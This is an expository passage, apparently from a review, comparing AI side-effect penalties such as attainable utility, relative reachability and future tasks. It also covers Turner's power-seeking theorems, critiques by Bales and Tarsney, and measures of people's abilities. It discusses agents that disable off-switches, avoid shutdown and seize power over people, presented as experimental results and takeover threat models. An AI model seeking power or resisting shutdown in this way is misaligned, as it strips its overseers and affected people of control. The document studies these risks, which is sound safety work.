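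*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a form of AUP as one of five rewards in strict order of priority. From highest to lowest, they cover waiting for a human's approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, the AUP penalty, and the task. In the one-round version, the penalty is the average change in a set of auxiliary scores, which the assistant has to estimate because it cannot observe everything. One of these scores can be for the off-switch, with a value of 1 if the assistant would turn off when it waits and the human says "off", and 0 otherwise.

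A score like this brings a person's power into the sum, because it records what the human could get by asking. It also describes the state itself, not what the AI could later turn it into. A robot that cut the wire would lose the full score, even if it could easily mend the wire. If the household robot had a similar score for whether the resident can open her own door, locking her in would lower that score by the same amount with or without the key. But somebody has to think of including that score, and Nayebi's proofs do not depend on including the switch or any other particular score.

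Han and Boyle (*From Emergence to Reversibility*, 2026) describe AUP as protecting the future options of a single agent. In their own work on systems of many AI agents, they want to protect the human supervisor's options.

Overman and Bayati make the largest change. They keep the sum of absolute differences from a cautious baseline action, but replace the Q-values with scores from any source, such as smaller AI models that rate each proposed action. They also drop the scale and let λ change during use:

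new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here the loss measures how bad the last action was, on a scale from 0 to 1. The designer will tolerate bad outcomes at a rate of α, and η sets the size of the adjustment to λ. With both α and η at 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01, so nine harmless actions cancel the increase from one very bad one. The average loss provably settles at or below α in the long run if the baseline action is always harmless.

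They tried this on text adventure games in which a player can lie, steal and betray. In one game, an AI player without the penalty committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5 per cent. With targets of 5, 10 and 15 per cent, the rates over a hundred steps were 6.2, 10.9 and 12.7 per cent. Five smaller models supplied the scores, one of them for how far each action respected people's autonomy. That model would presumably give a locked door a bad score whoever had the key. But the penalty would then reflect how the model scored what the robot did to the resident, and would no longer measure anybody's power.

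Overman and Bayati also list limitations of their method. Someone has to observe the losses, and in practice the true outcome may be reported late, rarely, or by a judge who makes mistakes. A harmless baseline action can be hard to specify. They also consider the method poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average over a long run. This is a serious gap for a descendant of AUP, which was meant for cases like the robot that smashes the machine once, before anyone can correct its reward.

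## Relative reachability and future tasks: penalties on what can no longer be done

Under AUP, the household robot could lock the resident in with almost no penalty. Other impact measures are based on which states of the world the robot can still bring about, or on how the world differs from one without the robot.

To compare them, suppose a robot is carrying a box down a hall, with a vase against one wall and a passer-by walking along the other. One short cut would knock over and break the vase. Another would run into the passer-by and break her leg. The robot can't mend either, and neither accident is part of its task, so both are side effects. If the designers describe the hall only by whether the vase is whole and whether the passer-by is unhurt, it has four possible states: both are fine, only the vase is broken, only the passer-by is hurt, or both accidents have happened.

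### Relative reachability

Some earlier methods gave an agent the maximum penalty whenever it could no longer return to its starting state, so one broken vase cost as much as a hundred. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, look at every state the world could be in:

1. Find how quickly the robot could reach each state from the present one if it did its best. The state scores γ^N, where N is the number of steps, so a state the robot is already in scores 1 and one it can never reach scores 0.
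2. Do the same from the baseline state, for example the one that would have followed from doing nothing.
3. For each state, subtract the present score from the baseline score. If the state has become easier to reach, count 0.
4. Average the results over all states.

With R(x; s) for the score of state *s* starting from *x*, and |S| for the number of states, the penalty is

d = (1/|S|) × sum over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(present; s), 0).

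The designers multiply this by a weight β and subtract it from the reward.

In the hall example, suppose γ is 1, so that delay makes no difference. At first the robot can reach all four states. Once it has broken the vase, it can no longer reach the two in which the vase is whole, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks the passer-by's leg instead, it can no longer reach the two states in which she is unhurt, and the penalty is again 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues do the same calculation for two vases, and the arithmetic doesn't change when a person replaces one of them.

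The order of the accidents matters. With the stepwise baseline, a robot that has already broken the vase loses access to only one more state by running into her, so the penalty for her leg falls to 0.25. In a world that contains only a hundred vases, the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one and just under 1 for breaking all of them at once, so the measure penalizes breaking a hundred vases only about twice as much as breaking one.

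The researchers tested the measure on small boards like those in the AUP experiments. In one, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry person, and the agent has to reach a goal square without taking the dish. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the dish, because a state with uneaten sushi would otherwise become unreachable. When the baseline was inaction, it left the dish alone, but only because the sushi would have disappeared anyway. It would also have left the dish alone if the belt had ended in a waste bin.

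In a test where the agent could push a box into a corner, relative reachability passed with every baseline, while the older all-or-nothing measure always failed. Any push made the exact starting state unreachable, so the older measure gave the agent no reason to avoid the corner. Attainable utility did as well as relative reachability in these tests when both used the stepwise baseline, so the results don't show whether it is better to count goals or states.

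Relative reachability did worse with an off-switch. Measured against a baseline in which it never acted, the agent disabled the switch if the formula penalized only losses and left it alone if the formula penalized gains too. This partly confirms what Turner and colleagues expected. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing gains can also hinder changes that people want. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) goes back to penalizing only losses, averaged over several value functions for situations that the agent imagines. This part of the method gives an agent no reason to leave an off-switch alone.

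### Future tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue that it matters which states a robot can still reach because "we may want the agent to perform other tasks" in the same place afterwards. They therefore reward the agent for staying able to do those tasks.

At each step, the agent imagines that its present task is over and a new one begins in the world as it has left it. The new task is to reach a particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. Reaching it earns a reward of 1, or less if the agent takes longer. The agent multiplies the reward it could expect from the new task by a weight β and adds the result to the reward for its present task.

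On its own, a reward for keeping future tasks possible gives the agent a reason to interfere. If somebody is about to eat the sushi, the agent takes it away, because eating it would make every later task that involves it impossible. The solution is to imagine a second agent that has done nothing since the start. Both agents attempt the same future task, and the real one is rewarded only when both have completed it. If the idle agent could never do a task, the real one gains nothing by keeping it possible.

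In a world without chance, this method gives an agent the same incentives as relative reachability. If the real agent needs n steps to reach a goal and the idle one needs m, the task is worth the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ. The shortfall from what the idle agent could get alone is then

γᵐ − min(γⁿ, γᵐ) = max(γᵐ − γⁿ, 0),

which is the loss that relative reachability adds up. With γ at 0.9, the average value of a future task in the undamaged hall is (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.81)/4, or about 0.90. Breaking the vase reduces it to 0.43, and so does breaking the passer-by's leg.

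The experiments used the sushi restaurant, a vase on the shortest path, the box, and two rooms where boxes stand between the agent and two or three coins. The table gives the average number of harmful acts per round.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For staying able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
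| Future tasks, without the idle agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, with the idle agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, with the idle agent, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Collecting a coin makes it disappear, so an agent rewarded for being able to return to the starting state loses that reward whether or not it pushes the boxes against the walls, and it pushes them there. The future-task agent goes around the boxes. The exact method works where it can run, but it ran out of memory with only three coins, and the neural network that replaced it allowed about one side effect per round in that case.

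Because the idle agent has done nothing since the start, the real one again has a reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding every state in which the task is complete. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent that keeps earning rewards after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

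### A penalty on any predictable difference

An older proposal doesn't involve reaching anything. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted to make even a very powerful AI safe by keeping its effects on the world small. The designers first choose a large and varied set of measurable facts, perhaps billions of them. The paper's examples include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Then they arrange for a signal to switch the AI on, with a tiny chance that the signal fails. The AI estimates how likely each combination of values V is if the signal arrives (X) and if it does not (¬X). The penalty is the largest difference:

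R = max over V of |P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X)|.

The AI maximises its task score minus μR, where μ is a weight.

Suppose the list of facts includes the vase and the passer-by's leg, and that both would certainly have been fine without the robot. If the robot breaks the vase, the combination "vase broken, leg whole" goes from probability 0 to probability 1, so R is 1. R is also 1 if it breaks only her leg, or both the leg and the vase. Taken literally, the formula can also make R too small. With billions of facts that nobody can predict exactly, every complete combination has a probability near zero with or without the AI, so the largest difference would be tiny unless the AI made the future much more predictable. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula could work, but they do not settle on one and report no experiments.

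The formula penalizes good changes as well as bad ones, so a low-impact AI would refuse to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for the Earth. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by having two AIs each compute one coordinate as if the other AI were switched off, so that neither expects the laser to hit. *Worrying about the Vase* quotes Krakovna making a similar complaint about symmetric distance measures, under which an agent is penalized as much for saving a vase as for breaking one.

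They do exclude differences that nobody could have foreseen. In their example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, so he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and his vote wins her the election. The AI could not have predicted this, so serving the apricots should not count as high impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal is the only one of the three that penalizes an AI for *affecting* the world. Relative reachability and future tasks penalize it for losing the ability to *effect* something, as AUP does in part. In the locked room, the robot can still reach every state in which the resident is free as long as it keeps the key, so relative reachability gives it a small penalty or none. If "the resident is free" is on Armstrong and Levinstein's list, locking the door changes the expected world, so their proposal penalizes the robot even if it keeps the key.

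As Naiff and Goel point out, an AI also can't avoid a penalty on the state of the world by building a helper, because the formula covers changes to the world whoever makes them.

### Who does the reaching

Krakovna and colleagues define a state as reachable if the AI's own best plan would lead to it. The future-tasks method likewise assumes that the AI will do the later tasks, and people's only role is that they might set those tasks. So in the hall, the vase and the passer-by get equal penalties because both methods measure what the robot can do.

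Suppose we count the states the passer-by can reach. While she is well, she can knock the vase over or fall and break her leg, so she can also reach all four states. If the robot breaks the vase, she can still reach two. If it breaks her leg, she can't get to the vase, so she can reach only the state she is in.

| Who does the reaching (γ = 1) | Penalty for the vase | Penalty for the leg |
|---|---|---|
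| The robot | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A robot that can mend vases and set bones | 0 | 0 |
| The passer-by | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Nobody (Armstrong and Levinstein) | 1 | 1 |

The extra 0.25 penalty for her leg comes from what she can no longer do. When the robot does the reaching, an accident adds this penalty only if it disables the robot.

A more skilful robot is also freer to do harm. If it can set bones, it can still reach every state in which the passer-by is unhurt, so breaking her leg incurs no penalty when γ is 1 and only a small one otherwise. Naiff and Goel conclude more generally that a powerful enough agent can take high-impact actions and still keep its ability to achieve its goals. The robot may not need to be able to set bones itself. If a neighbour would fetch a doctor while the robot stands idle, the robot can still reach a state in which she is unhurt, because the formula includes what other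 people are likely to do. The formula leaves out what people could do but won't. If she can climb the stairs but never will, whatever the robot does, no state in which she is upstairs is reachable, and her losing the ability adds nothing to the penalty.

### Equal weights, and what the designers say about them

Breaking the vase and breaking the leg get equal penalties partly because the designers' description gives each the same number of states. A more detailed description can make the penalty for the vase larger. If the vase can stand in any of nine places, and the designers still record only whether the passer-by is hurt, there are twenty states. Breaking the vase puts eighteen of them out of reach, while breaking her leg puts only ten out of reach.

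Lindner and colleagues make the general objection with a chemical plant. An AI gets a reward for output and a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen, and a larger penalty only makes it shut the plant down. Naiff and Goel give a more extreme case from Armstrong. An AI works out that it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that the planets' orbits will shift noticeably within a billion years. Killing everybody would be trivial by comparison if impact is measured by the mass displaced.

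The designers accept much of this. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 giving each state a weight, which the agent could learn from human feedback, and in 2020 suggested learning which future tasks are likely in the same way. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said an impact measure that takes no account of human values might not be possible, and that this need not matter much. Her example is water spilling into a swimming pool, which matters only if the water was special.

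Weighting the states has a limited effect, however. If every state in which the passer-by is unhurt gets a weight of 100 and the others get 1, breaking her leg loses two states of weight 100, for a total of 200. Breaking the vase loses one state of weight 100, in which both are fine, and one of weight 1, for a total of 101. The leg therefore counts for less than twice as much as the vase, and no larger weight would bring it above twice unless the designers valued a hall with a broken vase above the same hall with a whole one.

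Putting the weights on goals works better. The goal "the passer-by is unhurt" doesn't depend on the vase, so the designers could give it a weight of 100 and "the vase is whole" a weight of 1. Krakovna and colleagues' general formula, which covers both relative reachability and attainable utility, allows this. But somebody then has to write down the goals, which random goals and equal weights were meant to avoid.

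Naiff and Goel think learning what people count as impact should still be easier than learning everything they value, because people agree more about impact. They say Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful. When people disagree, a cautious designer can use the highest estimate anyone gives.

The problem of weights remains in newer work. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) describes a way to teach an agent skills that each control chosen features of its surroundings, with a penalty for any change to the other features since the start. Because the features have different ranges, the researchers scale them so that each can add at most the same amount to the penalty, 10 for two of their algorithms and 2 for a third. With this scaling, a broken vase and a broken leg would again add the same penalty. The formula would let a designer give the leg more weight, but the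 researchers chose a single number for all the features.

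## From the AI's abilities to people's abilities: the inference behind the penalty

A broken leg matters more than a broken vase because it takes more away from somebody. Turner's essay series "Reframing Impact" builds a theory of impact on this idea. In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) observes that a traffic jam matters a lot to commuters who are running late but to hardly anyone else. If the sun were about to explode, it would matter to almost anyone on Earth, whatever they wanted from life, but not to an alien in a distant solar system. Impact also depends on expectations. People who had grown up expecting the explosion would be overjoyed to learn that it wasn't coming, while the same fact changes nothing for us.

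The next essay in the series explains all these cases by saying that something has an impact on you if it changes your ability to get what you want. This is the outcome tradition's idea of power, applied to the person affected. If an AI's impact on a village is the change in what the villagers can do, the obvious thing to measure is their abilities. But the AUP penalty is calculated only from what the AI can do, so Turner needs an argument that connects the two.

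### Why a catastrophic AI would be seeking power

The argument is about motives, and it has six steps:

1. A catastrophe for people is an event that destroys their ability to get what they want.
2. The events that would do this to humanity would do it for almost any goals that people might have.
3. As long as people keep control of their future, they keep most of this ability.
4. Realistically, an AI would take control from people only to become better able to reach its own goals.
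5. So an AI that cannot profit from gaining power has no reason to cause a catastrophe.
6. A penalty on changes in the AI's own abilities makes gaining power unprofitable.

Turner sums up the third and fourth steps in his catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds that the optimal policies for unaligned goals tend to be catastrophic because the AI has an incentive to seek power. An optimal policy is the plan that best achieves a goal, and a goal is unaligned if its optimal policy does not do what people want.

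Any event could be a catastrophe for some goal. If someone's only goal were that nobody ever tie a shoelace, the first tied shoelace would be a catastrophe for them. Turner replies that human goals are less fragile. Given time, energy and one another's help, people can usually find another way to live well, so only a general loss of ability is catastrophic for them. This argument is convincing for an asteroid strike, but less so for a people who lose their language or burial grounds and can still do nearly everything else.

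Turner allows exceptions to the claim about motives. An AI might simply want to hurt people, or it might accidentally set off a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid. He also limits the conjecture to a single capable AI, leaving out harm that builds up as many people deploy similar systems.

The fifth step needs a stronger claim than the conjecture as worded. If unaligned goals merely *tend* to lead to catastrophe through power-seeking, an AI with no interest in power could still cause one in some other way. When readers pressed him on this, Turner accepted a stronger reading, on which the best plan for any goal that isn't malicious is catastrophic only because of power-seeking. He was 70 per cent confident in the conjecture and, assuming it is true, 85 per cent confident that an ideal version of the penalty would prevent catastrophe, which gives about 60 per cent for both together.

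The ideal version penalizes the AI for changes in its power itself, but the working formula relies on a list of auxiliary goals, which can miss some of those changes. An AI might become much better at its main goal while its scores on the list barely move. For very capable AIs, Turner therefore leaned towards penalizing any increase in the AI's ability to achieve its main goal. He reasoned that an AI seeks power to do better at that goal, so it has no reason to seek power if the penalty for doing better always outweighs the gain.

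### Power as an average over goals

To make the fourth step more than an intuition, Turner and four co-authors defined a formal measure of power in 2021 and proved theorems about it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* restates the measure, which they write as POWER, and the theorems. Leaving out some notation, the POWER of an agent in a state *s* is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)].

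V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect for a given goal from *s* onwards, and R(s) is the reward it already gets for being in *s*. The formula subtracts R(s) because power concerns what the agent can still bring about. The factor in front turns the total over time into an average per step, which stays finite when γ is close to 1 and distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

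For example, a robot at a fork can go to a lobby or a cupboard. From the lobby, it must choose one of three rooms and stay there for good. In the cupboard, somebody will switch it off for good. A goal assigns each state, including "off", a random number between 0 and 1. From the cupboard, the robot has only one possible future, which is worth 0.5 on average, so its POWER there is 0.5. From the lobby, it can pick the best of three futures, which is worth 0.75 on average, so its POWER there is 0.75.

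According to the first theorem, a state with more options has at least as much POWER as a state with fewer, for most goals. One state has more options than another if the futures open from it contain a copy of the futures open from the other, once we relabel the states. "Most" means that if we shuffle any assignment of rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles give more POWER to the state with more options as give more to the other.

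According to the second theorem, moving towards the larger set of options is also the best plan for most goals, in the same sense, as long as the agent has no other way into either region. If one of the robot's four final states gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, going to the lobby is best in three of the four cases. Turner and his co-authors conclude that agents tend to avoid being switched off, because being off leaves them too few options for most goals.

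These theorems are not about people. The step to people is a conjecture at the end of the same paper, that agents with γ close to 1 will tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment." Turner cautions that the theorems cover only agents that plan perfectly and can see the whole state of the world. He also now thinks the essays were wrong to treat a reward as the trained system's goal. Reward changes a system during training, but the system may end up with a different goal. If so, the behavior that is best for most rewards is a weaker guide to what most trained systems will do.

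### When one agent's gain is another's loss

Stavrianos and Turner extended POWER to several agents in 2021. They hold the other agents' behaviour fixed and measure how well one agent could do, on average over its goals, if it responded as well as possible.

One agent's gain has to be another's loss only in a constant-sum game, in which the payoffs always add up to the same total. Each agent could keep doing what it is doing, so its POWER is at least its current payoff. The agents' POWER therefore adds up to at least the fixed total, and to exactly that total in an equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. If the AI's POWER is 0.3 higher in one equilibrium than in another, everyone else's combined POWER must be 0.3 lower.

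Even in a constant-sum game, one player can gain POWER without the other losing any when somebody plays badly. Consider a smuggler who crosses one of two bridges each night and a customs officer who can watch only one. The winner gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both choose by tossing a coin, neither can do better than 0.5. Now suppose the officer always watches the north bridge while the smuggler keeps tossing his coin. The smuggler could get through every night by taking the south bridge, so his POWER has risen from 0.5 to 1. The officer still couldn't do better than 0.5 against a coin, so his POWER hasn't changed.

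Most dealings between people are not constant-sum. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so meek that each would go along with any topping another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody's power reduces anyone else's. POWER allows for this case, though Hobbes's early definition of power as one man's excess over another rules it out. Tarsney adds that power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way, because I can get my outcome only if you can't prevent it. He leaves open exactly when most agents would have reason to disempower others.

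### Two wells

In an invented example, a village has one well. An AI that makes bricks nearby needs water for almost everything it might do. It considers either taking over the well and fencing it off, or drilling a second well and letting the villagers use the water it doesn't need. The figures are averages over many goals, and every auxiliary goal on the AI's list changes by the average amount.

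| Plan | AI's ability | Villagers' ability | Sum of the two | AUP penalty with λ at 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the only well | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.5 → 0.2 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Dig a second well | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.5 → 0.6 | 1.0 → 1.4 | 0.40 |

In both plans the AI gains 0.3, which is 0.6 of the 0.5 it could attain by doing nothing, and multiplying by λ gives a penalty of 0.40. If water is worth 0.3 to the AI's task, the penalty stops it from fencing off the villagers' well and also from drilling a well that would help them. If water is worth 0.5, the AI goes ahead, and the penalty gives it no reason to prefer one plan to the other. It will probably take the villagers' well, since drilling takes longer than putting up a fence.

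The inference from the AI's gain to the villagers' loss holds for the fence but not for the drill. Bales explains in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* why it can't hold in general. He says that power-over, unlike power-to, has a dual nature, since one person cannot hold it illegitimately without disempowering someone else. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do many things, and the patients can do more as well. Arguments that AIs will seek power because it helps with almost any goal are about power-to, so concluding directly from them that people will lose power changes the meaning of "power" partway through.

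Bales then says that repairing the inference would require considering how the AI gets its resources and what it does with them. A new mining method can increase the stock for everybody, but theft takes from somebody, and ordinary buying can too when the cheap supply is limited. The AI could also use power-to that it gained innocently to get power over people.

Adding "the villagers have water" to the auxiliary goals would not separate the plans as the designers might hope, just as listing the resident's freedom did not stop the household robot from locking her in. Turner describes a raider who seizes someone's settlement. The raider can return the land, but that doesn't help the owner, because the raider doesn't have to return it.

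### Which disempowerment the theorems are about

Bales distinguishes three things people might mean by human disempowerment. *Domination* is being subject to illegitimate power-over, which he contrasts with the power of an honourable basketball coach who directs the players with their consent and for their good. *Incapacitation* is losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, including getting food and shelter and having friends. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. Fencing off the well incapacitates the villagers. If the AI then sells them water in return for work on terms they can't refuse, it probably dominates them too.

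*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that power in the theorems fits none of the three, because POWER is only the ability to achieve a range of goals. An AI that puts itself in the best position to save the whales, or to benefit humanity, is seeking power in this sense. This is correct, but it doesn't show that POWER is unrelated to the three. They describe what happens to people, while the theorems calculate POWER for the AI. If we calculated the villagers' POWER before and after the AI fenced off the well, the drop would come quite close to incapacitation, although Bales is interested only in the abilities that a good life needs. The theorems can't provide this calculation because they have only one agent.

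The paper makes three further objections, and they do different amounts of damage to the case for AUP.

One objection is that the theorems support the wrong premise. Arguing that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe requires showing that many AIs would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Money helps with many human goals, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. A theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't show that an AI would pursue power to that degree. It is also unclear whether disempowering people keeps the most options open for an AI, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

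Another objection is that designers could easily remove the danger if the theorems fully explained it. They could replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the AI only counts sheep and can never leave. In the robot's case, if the cupboard led to nine sheep-counting rooms instead of one "off" state, its POWER there would be 0.9, against 0.75 in the lobby, and most goals would send the robot to the cupboard. Either AIs are this easy to lure away, and we have little to fear, or a clever AI would see that all nine rooms are much the same. In the second case, it is just as doubtful that we can learn anything about shutdown from "off" being a single state.

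It seems right that a clever AI would not be fooled, and this is a problem for AUP too. With random goals over states, nine ways of counting sheep are scored as nine different things worth having. An AI could therefore keep a high score for its abilities in a place where it can't affect anything people care about.

The third objection is to counting shuffled goals at all. Suppose someone values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would give him a robber's values, but that doesn't show he could easily have been a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to his options wouldn't make it more likely. Training shapes an AI's goals as upbringing shapes a person's, so we can't infer much about the chance of getting a bad goal from how many are in a list.

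These points weaken the prediction that AIs will seek power, but they do less to weaken the case for the penalty. That case rests on the conditional claim that *if* an AI is going to cause a catastrophe, it will do so by gaining power. If an AI doesn't seek power, the penalty would still hinder it when it tries to dig wells, but the designers would lose only some usefulness. To refute the case for the penalty, a critic has to find catastrophes that an AI could cause without gaining power. For instance, run-off from an AI's kiln might poison the village's only water. If the AI gets its own water elsewhere, its abilities don't change, and the penalty may be nearly zero.

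### Whether agents seek power by default

Tarsney tries to save part of the prediction without the assumptions about rewards. He describes an agent's power by the set of probability distributions over final outcomes that it could bring about. He imagines an agent with randomly generated preferences over these outcomes, which chooses whatever is best on average by those preferences. If one position offers everything another offers and more, such an agent is more likely to choose it. If the position extends its options in every direction, as more money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will take some risk to get there.

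However, real options are rarely so easy to rank. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is equally happy with the rest prefers the first position, because it can avoid that outcome for certain instead of with probability 5/6. An agent that wants only one of the four prefers the second, because it can get that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

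POWER avoids the problem only by assuming how common each kind of goal is. In AUP, the designers make a similar choice when they write the list of auxiliary goals. The penalty for the same move may be small if most of those goals are easy to satisfy and large if most are hard to satisfy.

The exception is an agent close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every goal, so the prediction is much stronger for AIs with a real chance of getting near it. Tarsney thinks that in a crowded world where nobody can hope for absolute power, and where seeking power is risky and rules out pleasant alternatives such as a quiet life, knowing that power is useful may not help us much to predict what AIs will do. He does not claim that actual AIs will have anything like random goals.

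Bales reaches a similar conclusion by starting from people's disempowerment. He argues that its worst forms become likely if AIs have goals that span long periods and large areas, and that more resources always help to achieve. Less ambitious systems might prefer to trade with people, as countries often find they lose less by trading than by fighting. An AI also gains most from controlling people when it is strong enough to do so but still needs their labour, or when their resistance could still threaten it. He considers the evidence for the more extreme assumptions speculative.

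### What the cautious proxy secures

Defenders of the penalty can accept much of this. Turner asks in his thesis whether we can build capable AIs with limited impact before we know how to make their goals match ours. For that purpose, it is an advantage that the formula doesn't mention people, because nobody has to teach the AI what a person is, where the villagers are or what they want from their well. A measure that depended on these things would fail when the AI misunderstood them. The penalty depends instead on the AI's own ability to do things like make bricks or find water, which it has to estimate anyway.

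The proxy also covers a case that a measure of the villagers' abilities might miss. Bales describes a future in which people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AIs take the rest of the galaxy and decide what becomes of it. Everyone can still do what they could do before, but Bales counts humanity as largely disenfranchised. A penalty on the AI's own gains would be enormous in this case.

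The inference is strongest for the event that worries Turner most, an AI acquiring enough power to take control from humanity, because an AI could hardly do that without becoming able to do far more than before. The inference is weak for most of what happens to particular people, because an AI can ruin them without gaining any power and can gain a lot of power while helping them. Turner's method of starting with a high λ and lowering it would be safe if catastrophic plans needed, say, ten times as much extra power as reasonable ones.

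That margin depends on the AI starting with modest POWER. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER can't exceed 1, so an AI with a POWER of 0.95 can gain at most 0.05, however much it takes from people. Bales notes that people may voluntarily hand AIs a great deal of power. If the village has already put its pumps, roads and stores under the AI's control, taking the last well might raise the AI's POWER from 0.95 to 0.97 while the villagers' falls from 0.5 to 0.2. With λ at 0.67, the penalty is about 0.014. The penalty for digging the second well would be almost thirty times as large for the AI with a POWER of 0.5.

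## Measures that put people's abilities into the formula

AUP penalizes fencing off a village's only well as much as digging a second one. A measure of the villagers' abilities would instead record a loss of 0.3 for the fence and a gain of 0.1 for the new well. Several researchers have written formulas of this kind, and they have to answer questions that AUP can leave open, such as how an AI could know what other people are able to do and how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

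### Rewarding an AI for how well others can still do

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, start with an AI that does a job alone and then stops, after which others act in the place it has left. At every step the AI gets its ordinary reward, multiplied by a coefficient α₁. At the last step it also gets

α₂ × γ × [P(V₁) × V₁(s) + P(V₂) × V₂(s) + …],

where s is the state it leaves behind. Each V is a value function, which gives the total reward somebody can expect from a state onwards. The AI needn't know who will come next or what they will want, as long as it has a list of possible value functions and a probability for each. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring" coefficients. With α₂ at 0, the AI is indifferent to whoever comes after it.

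Suppose both coefficients and γ are 1, water is worth 0.5 to the brick-making AI wherever it comes from, and the villagers' ability is the only value function on the list. Fencing off the well earns 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and digging earns 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The AI will dig unless the work of digging reduces its reward by at least 0.4 more than putting up a fence does.

The future-tasks method also adds up value functions, but they all describe what the AI itself could do later. Without discounting, the simplest version of that method is a special case of this formula, in which the AI is its own successor.

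The researchers tested the idea on a board loosely based on Minecraft. Two agents each have to make a box, which requires wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. If α₂ is 0, the first agent leaves with the key and the other can never make its box. With a small positive α₂, the first agent puts the key back on its way out. With a larger one, it also brings extra wood and a spare hammer to the factory and leaves the key near the door where the second agent will enter. The agents' total reward is highest at an intermediate value of α₂, because beyond that the first agent goes to much more trouble than it saves the other.

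In another version, both agents work at the same time, and the first gets a share of the rewards that the second collects along the way. The first agent loses one point by returning the key and spares the second a loss of ninety, so it returns the key when α₂ exceeds 1/90. When α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent waits while the second uses the key first, which loses the first agent eight points and gains the second eight.

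The version with only a final reward counts only what the resident can expect when the household robot has finished. Whether the robot keeps the key to her room therefore no longer matters, but it could lock her in all day without losing anything, provided it opened the door just before it stopped. Alamdari and colleagues say that real life seldom divides into turns like this, and suggest that a robot working while the residents are out comes close. They also warn that an AI facing a large loss at the end may have a reason never to finish.

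A value function also doesn't separate what people can do from what happens to them. If it rains on a farmer's field, her V rises whether or not she has a rainmaking machine. So the formula measures something wider than power, as the researchers acknowledge when they refer to the "wellbeing and agency" of others.

The AI's behaviour also depends heavily on how the measure combines the values for different people. In one example, several agents take turns playing with a doll, and each leaves it somewhere for the next. If the AI maximises the average value, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If it maximises the lowest value, it puts the doll where the farthest agent has the shortest walk. A version that gives no credit for improvements leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one of them worse off.

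A designer can also give each person a separate coefficient. In one example, an AI and two other agents walk to an exit. One of the others owns a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points whenever anybody crosses it. If the AI's coefficient for the owner is 0, it cuts through the garden, and if the coefficient is 1, it walks around. If the coefficient is 10, the AI gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the long way too, even though the AI gives that agent the same weight as itself.

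Someone has to supply these coefficients and the value functions, and Alamdari and colleagues leave open where a realistic list of them would come from. They also note that different people's rewards may be on different scales, so giving everybody a coefficient of 1 may not treat them equally.

### Empowerment and the game companion

A measure called empowerment avoids asking what anyone wants. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions can determine what the agent later observes:

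empowerment = the largest possible value of Σ P(a) × P(o | a) × log₂ [P(o | a) / P(o)].

Here a is an action or a series of actions, o is a later observation, and the sum runs over all pairs of the two. "Largest possible" means that we choose the probabilities P(a) that maximize the sum. Empowerment is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of results the agent can choose between. If the resident can walk to any of eight rooms, her empowerment over the next few moves is 3 bits, and it falls to 0 if someone locks her in one of them.

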